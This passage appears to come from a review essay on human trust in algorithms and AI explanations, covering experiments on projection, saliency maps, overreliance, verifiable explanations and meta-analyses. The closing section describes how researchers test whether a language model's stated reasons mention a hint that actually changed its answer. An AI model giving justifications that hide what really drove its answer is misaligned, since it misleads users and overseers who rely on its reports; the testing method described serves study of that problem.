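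These results bear on the second premise of the empathic argument, that people learn what moves others by imagining themselves in their place. If this gives people knowledge of a judge's reasoning, they should have been able to say more about it than they could. A defender of the premise can reply that someone might predict a judge's decisions fairly well by imagining themselves as the judge and still be unable to list the steps, much as people can recognise a face without being able to say how. The ratings measure how well people feel they understand, so to test their actual understanding, researchers would have to ask them to predict the decisions of real judges and algorithms.

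### Whether the feeling comes from projection

Bonezzi and colleagues think the feeling of understanding someone else's judgement comes partly from projection, in which people assume that others think as they do. They tested this by changing how well people thought they understood their own judgement. Half of 400 participants read that ordinary people are pretty good at telling whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the other half read that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group felt they better understood how they would make the judgement themselves (4.53 compared with 3.98) and how a judge would make it (4.64 compared with 3.76). The two groups felt they understood an algorithm about equally well (3.96 compared with 3.99).

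Because the researchers assigned people to the two messages at random, the message probably caused the difference. It is less clear that projection was the reason. The message was about what ordinary people can do, and a judge is a person. Without imagining anything, a participant could have inferred from a general rule that a task most people find easy must involve simple reasoning when a judge does it.

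In the same experiment, people's understanding of their own judgement correlated at 0.76 with their understanding of the judge's and at 0.48 with their understanding of the algorithm's. This fits the idea that people project more onto humans than onto algorithms. Both correlations may be partly due to people who give high ratings to everything, which would explain why the correlation for the algorithm is well above zero even though the message had no effect on people's understanding of the algorithm.

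The next experiment varied how similar participants felt to the decision-maker. Another 400 people rated their understanding of how a radiologist or an algorithm finds osteoarthritis in scans. Half of them first wrote about fundamental ways in which they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. They rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25, compared with 4.17 among the others. The exercise made no significant difference to ratings of the algorithm, and people who did it no longer felt they understood the radiologist better than the algorithm.

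This is what one would expect if people understand a radiologist by assuming that the radiologist is like them. But the most obvious difference between a radiologist and most participants is years of medical training. Writing about that difference would remind participants that they do not know how to read a scan, and they could then lower their ratings without having imagined anything. The two experiments have different weaknesses, so together they support projection better than either does alone. They are also consistent with the fourth premise, that machines are not like us in the way that imagining them requires, or at least they show that people tend to treat algorithms that way when asked how they work.

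### From feeling to trust

*Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports a further experiment, in which Bonezzi and colleagues asked 300 people to imagine applying for a job, recording a video interview and failing the screening, and then to say how much they would trust the decision. Trust averaged 4.05 out of 7 when a recruiter had made the decision and 2.88 when an algorithm had. A third group first wrote about how they differed from a recruiter, and their trust in the recruiter averaged 3.63.

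The drop from 4.05 to 3.63 is the most direct evidence here that a sense of likeness causes trust, since the groups differed only in the writing exercise. It is a small drop, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The researchers also calculated how much of the gap between the recruiter and the algorithm went together with differences in felt understanding:

- Total gap in trust = 1.18 points
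- Part associated with felt understanding = 0.44 points, or about 37 per cent

The other 63 per cent must come from something else, such as a belief that algorithms are worse at judging interviews. Even the 37 per cent is partly correlational, because participants rated their understanding and their trust one after the other. Those who already trusted recruiters may have said they understood them for that reason.

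Cadario and colleagues tried to improve people's understanding of an algorithm that checks moles for cancer. Some participants saw a simple diagram showing that the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, and reports a high risk if the mole looks more like the cancerous ones. People judging a doctor saw a similar diagram of the doctor's process. In one experiment, people who saw no diagram were less willing to use a service that relied on the algorithm than one that relied on a doctor (4.61 compared with 5.18 out of 7). Among those who saw a diagram, the two scores were almost identical (5.31 and 5.32). In another experiment, the gap was about half as large with the diagram as without it.

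The researchers also ran two Google ads for a real skin cancer app. One said that the algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous, and the other said that it checked how similar they were to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Across 14,013 showings, 6.4 per cent of people who saw the second ad clicked on it, compared with 3.3 per cent for the first. The second ad may have sounded more specific, and clicking on an ad does not show that someone would trust the app's diagnosis.

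A diagram of a program comparing pictures gives people a rule for predicting what the program will do, but it does not help them imagine being the program. Cadario and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a feeling of understanding can make people more willing to depend on a decision-maker even when the feeling does not come from imagination. This weakens the conclusion of the empathic argument more than it weakens any single premise, because it points to another source for the feeling that imagination was supposed to supply.

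Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, argue that the mere prospect of an explanation can give people the illusion that they understand an algorithm. If so, a lender might make its officers feel better informed about a credit model by adding a button that offers an explanation, even if none of them ever press it.

The illusion about humans may also help explain why people ask for more transparency from machines. In three surveys of about 200 people each, Bonezzi and colleagues asked whether a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information. Participants supported this requirement more strongly for algorithms than for humans in sentencing (5.79 versus 5.17 out of 7), hiring (5.66 versus 4.73) and medical diagnosis (5.77 versus 5.43). The researchers ask whether this standard is unfairly high when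 an algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Emma Young, who writes for the British Psychological Society, replies that clear evidence of that accuracy would surely do more to persuade a sceptical public. Neither the surveys nor the trust experiment gave participants any accuracy figures, so they do not show whether accuracy or explanation would matter more.

### Expecting a machine to see what people see

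People may still project onto algorithms, even if they do so less than onto humans. Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs and asked them to predict which of two labels, the true one or one other, an image classifier had given each. The classifier was right on only 30, because the researchers had picked many photographs that it got wrong.

One group of 41 people saw only the photographs and predicted the true label 73 per cent of the time. Another group of 46 also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. The table shows how often each group predicted the classifier's label, as calculated from the researchers' regression.

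| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |
| Classifier wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| All photographs | 51% | 59% |

Without a map, people predicted the classifier well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. We would expect this if people put themselves in its place, because most of them would have named the objects correctly. The maps helped people foresee errors, but on the photographs the classifier got wrong, their predictions were still slightly worse than chance. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map than without it.

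Yang and colleagues also have a theory of how people use the maps. According to it, people start with what they would expect without a map, then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves for each label. In a simplified form:

- Odds of label A with the map = odds without the map × e^(λ × (similarity to own map for A − similarity to own map for B))

Here λ, which the researchers fit to the data, determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects people's predictions. Suppose someone sees a photograph and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the classifier labelled it "quill" and a 70 per cent chance that it labelled it "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.6 to the one they would draw for a quill and 0.4 to the one for a toaster. If λ is 5, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e, or about 2.7, which raises its chance from 30 to about 54 per cent.

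To test the theory, the researchers had other people mark the parts of each photograph that mattered for each label. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with participants' answers across the photographs, and were more accurate than predictions made without the maps. So people seem to judge a machine's explanation by how well it matches a human one. This supports Papenmeier and colleagues' explanation of why highlighted words lowered trust in their best program.

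But the evidence that people were projecting is indirect. The researchers did not ask participants what they saw in the photographs themselves. On easy pictures, someone who thinks "it will see what I see" makes the same prediction as someone who thinks "these programs are usually right". A better test would use pictures that people tend to get wrong, where the two beliefs lead to different predictions. The drawing task has a similar problem. People who drew maps for the wrong label were told to mark what they believed "the robot" had looked at, so they may have drawn their idea of a machine's explanation rather than their own.

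Both readings count against the fourth premise if it is a claim about what people assume, because participants did not treat the classifier as an alien mind that might give any answer. But the premise may still be true of the classifier itself, since expecting it to see what people see misled participants on two-thirds of the pictures it got wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Bonezzi and colleagues, because a person can expect a machine to give the answer they would give without feeling that they know how it gets there. For example, a loan officer may assume that a credit model will refuse the applicants any sensible person would refuse, and still rate their own understanding of the model at 3 out of 7.

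### What one right answer suggests about the next

Users of a language model choose which tasks to give it, so they have to predict more than a single label. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Users who see that the second model can do advanced calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If they asked it equal numbers of each kind of question, the second model, though more capable, would get only two-thirds of them right, while the first model, which they used only for arithmetic, would get all of its questions right.

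The researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people make such inferences. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimate. For example, seeing what a model knew about a television sitcom did not change their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those.

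This small model also learned to predict when people would revise their estimates. For random pairs, it put the chance of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. People seem to think that a model that fails an easy question will fail a hard one, but that success on an easy question is little evidence of success on a hard one. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it is less reliable for a language model, which may fail an easy question and get a hard one right.

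Vafa and colleagues found cases in which participants became more confident in a model that was about to fail. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend, but then got a simple sum wrong. It correctly tracked players as they swapped positions in a football match, but failed another puzzle with nearly the same wording. It correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

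The researchers then compared eight language models by how well people's expectations matched what each model could do. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user willing to rely on any answer that was more likely right than wrong. But it scored worst, at 0.379, for a user who required 99 per cent confidence, and so counted trusting a wrong answer as 99 times worse than passing up a right one. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, so people who saw its answers would expect more of it, and its remaining errors would do them more harm.

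This last result warrants caution because the scores for the very careful user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores also depend on the small model's estimates of what people would believe, and nobody in the study handed work to GPT-4. Current language models get many more of these benchmark questions right, and users have had years to learn where these models fail.

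The study bears on the third premise, that imagination works because human minds are alike. That likeness also lets people infer one ability from another, as with the bar exam. But Vafa and colleagues had no comparison group judging a person's answers, so it is only a guess that participants were applying what they know about people to the model. They might have been applying a rule about computers, or judging that two questions looked alike.

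### Seeing intentions and feelings in a machine

The first premise of the empathic argument is that people need some idea of what motivates an agent before they will trust it beyond its record. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people look for something similar in machines, considering whether a system seems ethical and sincere as well as how it performs. One study they describe, not yet peer-reviewed, covered 20 AI systems and found that performance was the better indicator of trust in Google Maps, while morality was the better indicator of trust in autonomous killer drones. A meta-analysis they cite found that performance predicted trust in robots and chatbots less well than it predicted trust in general algorithms and automated vehicles.

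People seem to treat machines as social agents in other ways. In virtual reality, they adjusted their moral judgements to agree with a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of people. In another unreviewed study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows that most people do not share philosophers' reservations about whether a machine can be an object of trust, though it does not settle the dispute.

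However, people can judge whose interests a machine protects without imagining its point of view. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. To make that judgement, a passenger only needs to know what the car will do in an accident. People may also follow a machine's advice without thinking well of the machine. In a study across several cultures, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

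In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who think a machine has feelings trust it more, as might be expected if empathy supports trust in machines. They asked 410 people how far a language model was capable of various mental states, from reasoning and planning to emotions and consciousness. The participants then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Those who attributed more intelligence to the model took more of its advice, while those who attributed more capacity for experience, such as emotion, took less.

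This is a correlation, since nobody can assign people at random to believe that a chatbot is conscious. People who see feelings in a language model may also differ in how much they know about these models or how often they use them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust a machine more once they see it as another being with experiences. Taking the model's advice was associated with believing that it was competent. Perceived feelings might matter more when the user needs loyalty or care than when the user only needs a correct answer.

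Kidder's evidence for empathy's second role was that people preferred human discretion to an algorithm's strict fairness principles. In a second study, Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) found that participants valued the freedom to depart from those principles but did not prefer a human decision-maker as such.

That finding only partly fits Kidder's account. A decision-maker needs discretion to act on an applicant's excuse, as the columnist did with GH's missed payments, but can also use it to favour an applicant who went to the same school as them. People may want decision-makers to have discretion because they hope for empathy, or because they hope an exception will go their way. The finding also suggests that people objected to rigid rules, and that objection would not apply in the same form to a language model that weighs each case individually.

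### Whether imagination grounds trust

In Bonezzi and colleagues' job interview experiment, people who had written about how they differed from a recruiter still trusted the recruiter more than the algorithm. This suggests that trust between people does not rest mainly on imagining oneself in another's place, but the test was weak. In a separate check, the writing exercise lowered how similar people felt to a recruiter from 4.86 to 3.68 out of 7, so they could probably still imagine being one. Participants also knew nothing about how good the recruiter or the algorithm was, and people may rely on imagination most when they have no record to go by. An experiment that varied both the record and the sense of similarity could show whether similarity still matters to someone who knows that a model has been right on 90 per cent of past loans.

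Projection can also lower trust in other people. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that people who notice that they favour applicants of their own sex may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer an algorithm. This is compatible with the empathic argument, which treats imagination as evidence of what moves someone, since that evidence can count against the person. But it means that people do not always trust a machine less when they cannot imagine themselves in its place.

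Imagination can lead people to trust without good reason. The writing exercise changed how much people trusted a recruiter even though nothing about the recruiter had changed, so at least that part of their trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. So was the willingness that Cadario and colleagues produced with their diagram, because the diagram would have looked just as clear if the program had been bad at finding cancer.

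## Whether explanations make trust track correctness

Cadario and colleagues' diagram could not have helped anyone notice a wrong diagnosis. To help users notice errors, an explanation has to widen the difference between how often they accept a model's right outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones. Either trust or accuracy can rise without that difference widening.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, and rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one. With invented numbers, explanations might change the results like this:

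| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 10 points |
| Right answers at the end | 64 + 8 = 72 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

The user ends with four more right answers. But they now accept more of both the right and the wrong outputs, and the acceptance rate has risen twice as much for the wrong ones. Trust has increased without becoming better calibrated. Accepting every output would have given 80 right answers, so the explanations helped only by bringing the user closer to accepting everything.

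Whether such a change raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

- Change in accuracy = share of outputs that are right × rise in their acceptance − share that are wrong × rise in their acceptance

In the example, this is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. If the model were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, the same change in the user's behaviour would cut the user's right answers from 60 to 55. The change raises the user's accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. When researchers test explanations with a very accurate model, people may therefore do better merely because they follow the model more often.

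### Explanations beside a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations made people more accurate, and reports that in every one the AI would have done better alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time by themselves and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

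They therefore ran an experiment with an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the 50 reviews in each set and 65 per cent of the 20 logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for a review or a short written argument for a logic question. Papantonis and Belle cite this experiment as evidence for showing a model's confidence.

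On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was better than the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed its mistakes and became wary of it.

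The team also tried explanations that argued for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve. On the logic questions, people who doubted the AI's answer still had three others to choose from.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Highlighted words are a post-hoc explanation, and an interpretable model might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes four experiments on such models with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added or subtracted an amount for each fact it used, such as the number of bathrooms. Others saw the same predictions from a black box. The formula used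 either two or eight facts about each flat, but all participants could see all eight.

The first experiment ended with two unusual flats. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this flat at $1.5 million, far too much. People who saw the two-fact formula estimated its price at $1.48 million on average. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw a black box, even though the formula showed where the mistake came from.

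The other unusual flat was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model overpriced it too. People without the model estimated its selling price more accurately than people with the model, and those who were shown the model's formula did worse than those who couldn't see it.

The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and gave similar results. In the third, participants priced every flat before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers considered two possible reasons. The extra numbers on the screen might normally distract people from a flat's odd layout, which participants in the third experiment had already studied. Or the difference might come from a step used only in the first two experiments, in which participants guessed the model's price before giving their own. People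 who saw the two-fact formula guessed more accurately than the other groups, so they may have started from too high a figure for the flats the model overpriced.

The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the formula still made people worse at correcting the model. This effect disappeared when a message in red warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That supports the idea that the formula overloads people with information, although the researchers did not measure attention directly. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning.

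### Faulty explanations

If people judge a model by its explanations, an absurd explanation should make them trust it less. Chu, Roy and Andreas tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), where 1,058 people guessed someone's age from a photograph. Most participants saw a model's prediction before they answered, and some also saw a map of the parts of the photograph that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

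The model and its predictions were the same throughout, but there were three kinds of map. Faithful maps came from the model itself and mostly marked the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. Faulty maps came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose backgrounds they had brightened or darkened according to the person's age. Random maps marked spots in the background and had nothing to do with any model.

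| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the explanations seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and faithful map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and faulty map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The prediction helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Giving the AI a name, Pat, and a picture brought the error down to 8.0 years, as low as with the faithful maps. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Neither the faulty nor the random maps significantly reduced trust, even when the prediction was poor. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since random maps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's and still been within the margin of error.

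Participants who ignored a random map made no mistake in this experiment, because the prediction still came from the good model, but they had no way of knowing that. One said that the AI was poor at recognising faces but that its ages sounded mostly right, so the participant went along with it. Someone who reasons like this has gone back to judging the prediction directly, and will not notice from the explanation when the model really is basing its prediction on the wall.

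In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested explanations given in words. Each of the 300 participants predicted either whether 50 real people had high incomes or whether 50 real defendants would reoffend. The explanation was a rule, a short list of facts sufficient to produce the AI's prediction whatever the other facts were. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

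People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so their trust tracked correctness to some extent. The explanations did not significantly change this. Of the 100 people who saw only the predictions, 10 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw explanations.

### Persuaded without reading

Explanations may raise trust in wrong outputs partly because people respond to being given any reason at all. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a researcher with five pages to copy asked people using a photocopier to let them go first. Sixty per cent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent when the researcher gave a real reason, and 93 per cent when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies").

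*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which people trusted an AI more simply because it gave an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. But Chu and colleagues' random maps did not increase trust, and in Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment, random highlights misled people less than faithful ones did. A plausible explanation may therefore make a wrong answer more persuasive than an empty explanation would.

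In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner and colleagues found by accident that people may read very little of an AI's explanations. Participants predicted which of 15 students would drop out of university, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. To check who was paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction.

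The test was harsher than it looks, because the AI had agreed with every one of these participants about that student. People spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees saves time, but then nobody checks for mistakes that the user and the AI share.

The analysis covered 283 people. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. Text explanations were the most persuasive, especially for people with no AI experience. When these people saw text, they switched 76.7 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 73.3 per cent if it was wrong, a gap of only 3.4 points. People with experience switched less, at 51.1 and 36.9 per cent. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not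 randomly assign experience and explored these subgroups only after seeing the data.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations written by a language model, also from an exploratory analysis. People relied on the predictions more when they saw these explanations, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and the accuracy of their decisions hardly changed.

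### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the user verify the AI's answer. They are interested in complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its answer, which a user can fully understand without knowing whether the answer is right.

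Mazes are their clearest example. An AI says a maze has a way through and highlights the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but the user can check the highlighted one by following it with a finger. If it runs through a wall, the user knows the explanation is wrong, though there might still be another way through.

The value of such an explanation depends on how much work it saves. Suppose solving a maze takes a minute, checking a path takes ten seconds, and the AI gives a good path for 80 mazes out of 100. A user who checks every path and then solves the other 20 mazes alone spends 1,000 seconds checking and 1,200 seconds solving, or about 37 minutes in total, compared with 100 minutes without the AI. If checking a path took 50 seconds, the total would be about 103 minutes, and the user would finish sooner without the AI.

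The same kind of explanation can let a user verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. Fok and Weld compare two AIs that highlight text. One answers where Albert Einstein was born by highlighting a sentence from a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm, which is enough to verify the answer. The other calls a film review positive and highlights the opening, which praises the special effects. The reviewer did write that praise, but goes on to say that the film was terrible. A user has to read the whole review to find that out, so the highlight saves no work.

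In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance, using five maze experiments with 731 people. They argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Compared with the AI's answer alone, a highlighted path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, which people could solve without much effort. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected overreliance. This is encouraging for designers, who can make explanations quicker to check.

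In the example of 100 questions, a user who could check most answers might accept 76 of the 80 right outputs and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates would be 75 points, and the user would have 92 right answers, compared with the model's 80.

### How well the claim holds up

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 comparisons, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but they also showed it without explanations.

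The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Some of their decisions are debatable. They say that written arguments allowed verification in some question-answering studies but not in Bansal and colleagues' study of logic questions, although a careful reader can look for a flaw in an argument. A stricter test would ask people to rate how easily they could check each explanation before the experiment was run. The five successful tasks may also have had something else in common, such as answers that are clearly right or wrong.

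The experiments on predicting flat prices, ages and reoffending fit the claim. People cannot learn what a flat will sell for from a formula, or a person's age from a map of wrinkles. None of the explanations in these experiments helped people tell good predictions from bad ones.

Some results fit this account less well. Explanations helped people with the AI's mistakes on book reviews, even though Fok and Weld say that highlights do not allow verification there. The red message about the bathrooms also helped, though it only showed people where to look and explained nothing about the model. An explanation can also reveal that an answer is unreliable without showing the right answer, as Fok and Weld accept. Their example is an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

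They give two reasons for thinking such cases are rare. An AI often makes a mistake for a credible reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who notices the bad reason may then reject the right answer. Their claim concerns decisions about single cases, so it is compatible with the asthma rule, which helped doctors correct a model before anyone used it. On this evidence, explanations that help people verify an answer have helped most consistently, but they are not the only kind that can help.

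### Making people think first

If people do not read explanations, a designer could try to make them think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports that these designs reduced overreliance more than plain explanations did, but that participants liked them less. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the designs than people who do not.

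Overreliance can fall without trust becoming better calibrated. In the example of 100 questions, suppose a designer made the user with explanations more cautious, so that they went back to accepting 64 right outputs and 12 wrong ones. Overreliance would fall from 80 to 60 per cent, but the user would have four fewer right answers. The same problem arises in the break-even calculation for interpretable models.

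Deciding before seeing the AI's advice had mixed results elsewhere. It seems to have protected people from the misleading formula in the third experiment on flats. In the age experiment, people who guessed before they saw the prediction ended with an average error of 8.5 years, no better than the 8.4 of people who saw it straight away. Spillner and colleagues' participants all decided first, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. They judged 65.5 per cent of students correctly at first and 72.3 per cent after the AI's advice, which was about the same as the AI's own accuracy.

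### What happens when researchers pool the results

A meta-analysis might give a clearer picture than single experiments, which differ in their tasks and users. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of explainability and trust. They found an average correlation of 0.196, so explainability statistically accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results varied widely between studies, and the reported spread suggests that the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

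Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in some places and weak in others, but by their own scale it is weak. They say they excluded qualitative studies, but describe 30 of the 90 studies as having measured trust with methods such as interviews, so it is unclear what they combined. In a separate essay, they suggest that when explanations fail to raise trust, people may already hold opposing views, find the explanation too technical or suspect that it is meant to manipulate them.

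The larger problem here is that their meta-analysis measures trust, mostly through questionnaires, without accounting for whether the AI was right. The user in the opening example would count as a success for explanations because that user trusts the model more. The inexperienced users in the dropout study would also count as successes, even though text explanations persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

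Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to the second comparison, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Performance is much closer to a measure of correctness, but it does not separate acceptance of right outputs from acceptance of wrong ones, so we cannot tell whether explanations changed nothing or had two effects that cancelled out.

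*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one kind of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 33 per cent). This came to 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the experiment's two comparisons. Unlike in the opening example, people showed no measurable loss in their ability to overrule wrong advice. But there was also no sign that explanations affected the use of right and wrong advice differently, so the evidence that trust became better calibrated is weak.

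Differences between tasks may explain much of the disagreement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors. If Fok and Weld are right, the average benefit of explanations across many tasks will always be disappointing, because people can check the answer in only a few of them.

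### When nobody can check the answer

In some tasks, such as lending, an explanation cannot show people whether the AI is right. A person can check a highlighted path through a maze by following it, but nothing in a loan application shows whether the applicant will lose a job next year. Fok and Weld use loans to question the usual measure of good reliance, which is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. They imagine two identical applications for which an AI predicts repayment. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual measure, the loan officer should have accepted the first prediction and rejected the second, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

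They propose judging reliance by what the user could have known. On this view, a user relies on a model appropriately by following it when it is more likely to be right than the user is. If a user is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

This also limits what the gap in the opening table can show. Suppose 100 applicants look the same in every respect and 80 of them will repay. The model predicts repayment for all of them, and an officer who cannot do better should accept every prediction. The officer then accepts 100 per cent of the right predictions and 100 per cent of the wrong ones, so the gap is zero and no explanation could widen it. For decisions that depend partly on chance, trust can at best track the probability that the model is right, which a well-calibrated confidence score gives the user directly.

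An explanation can still let an officer check a fact the model used, though not its prediction. If it lists two missed payments as the factors that lowered the score most, the officer can look at the bank statements and may find that one of the payments arrived on time. A score based on a false record is a mistake the officer can recognise before the loan is due. An officer with forty files to clear by evening will probably look only if the statements are already on the screen.

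## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A loan officer could paste an applicant's bank statements into a chatbot and ask whether the applicant can afford the loan. The chatbot might answer yes and add a paragraph about steady income and low rent. A credit model needs a separate method, such as LIME, to produce the explanation, usually as a list or a chart. A language model writes both the answer and the reasons, and its prose is just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

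That paragraph is a justification, which the model writes after its answer to argue that the answer is right. Many models also generate a long stretch of text before the answer, called a reasoning trace. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the trace can influence the answer but the justification cannot. The chatbot may also cite sources by linking to documents that the officer can open and compare with the answer.

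Users often see only part of a model's reasoning trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of the trace, possibly written by another model.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A justification can be useful even if its fidelity is low. If a chatbot's proof of a theorem is valid, it does not matter how the model found it. Fidelity matters when readers treat the reasons as a report of what influenced the answer, for example to judge whether the model will be right next time.

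To test fidelity, researchers introduce an influence whose effect they can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the stated reasons mention it:

- Fidelity rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

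Nisbett and Wilson's stocking test worked in much the same way on people.

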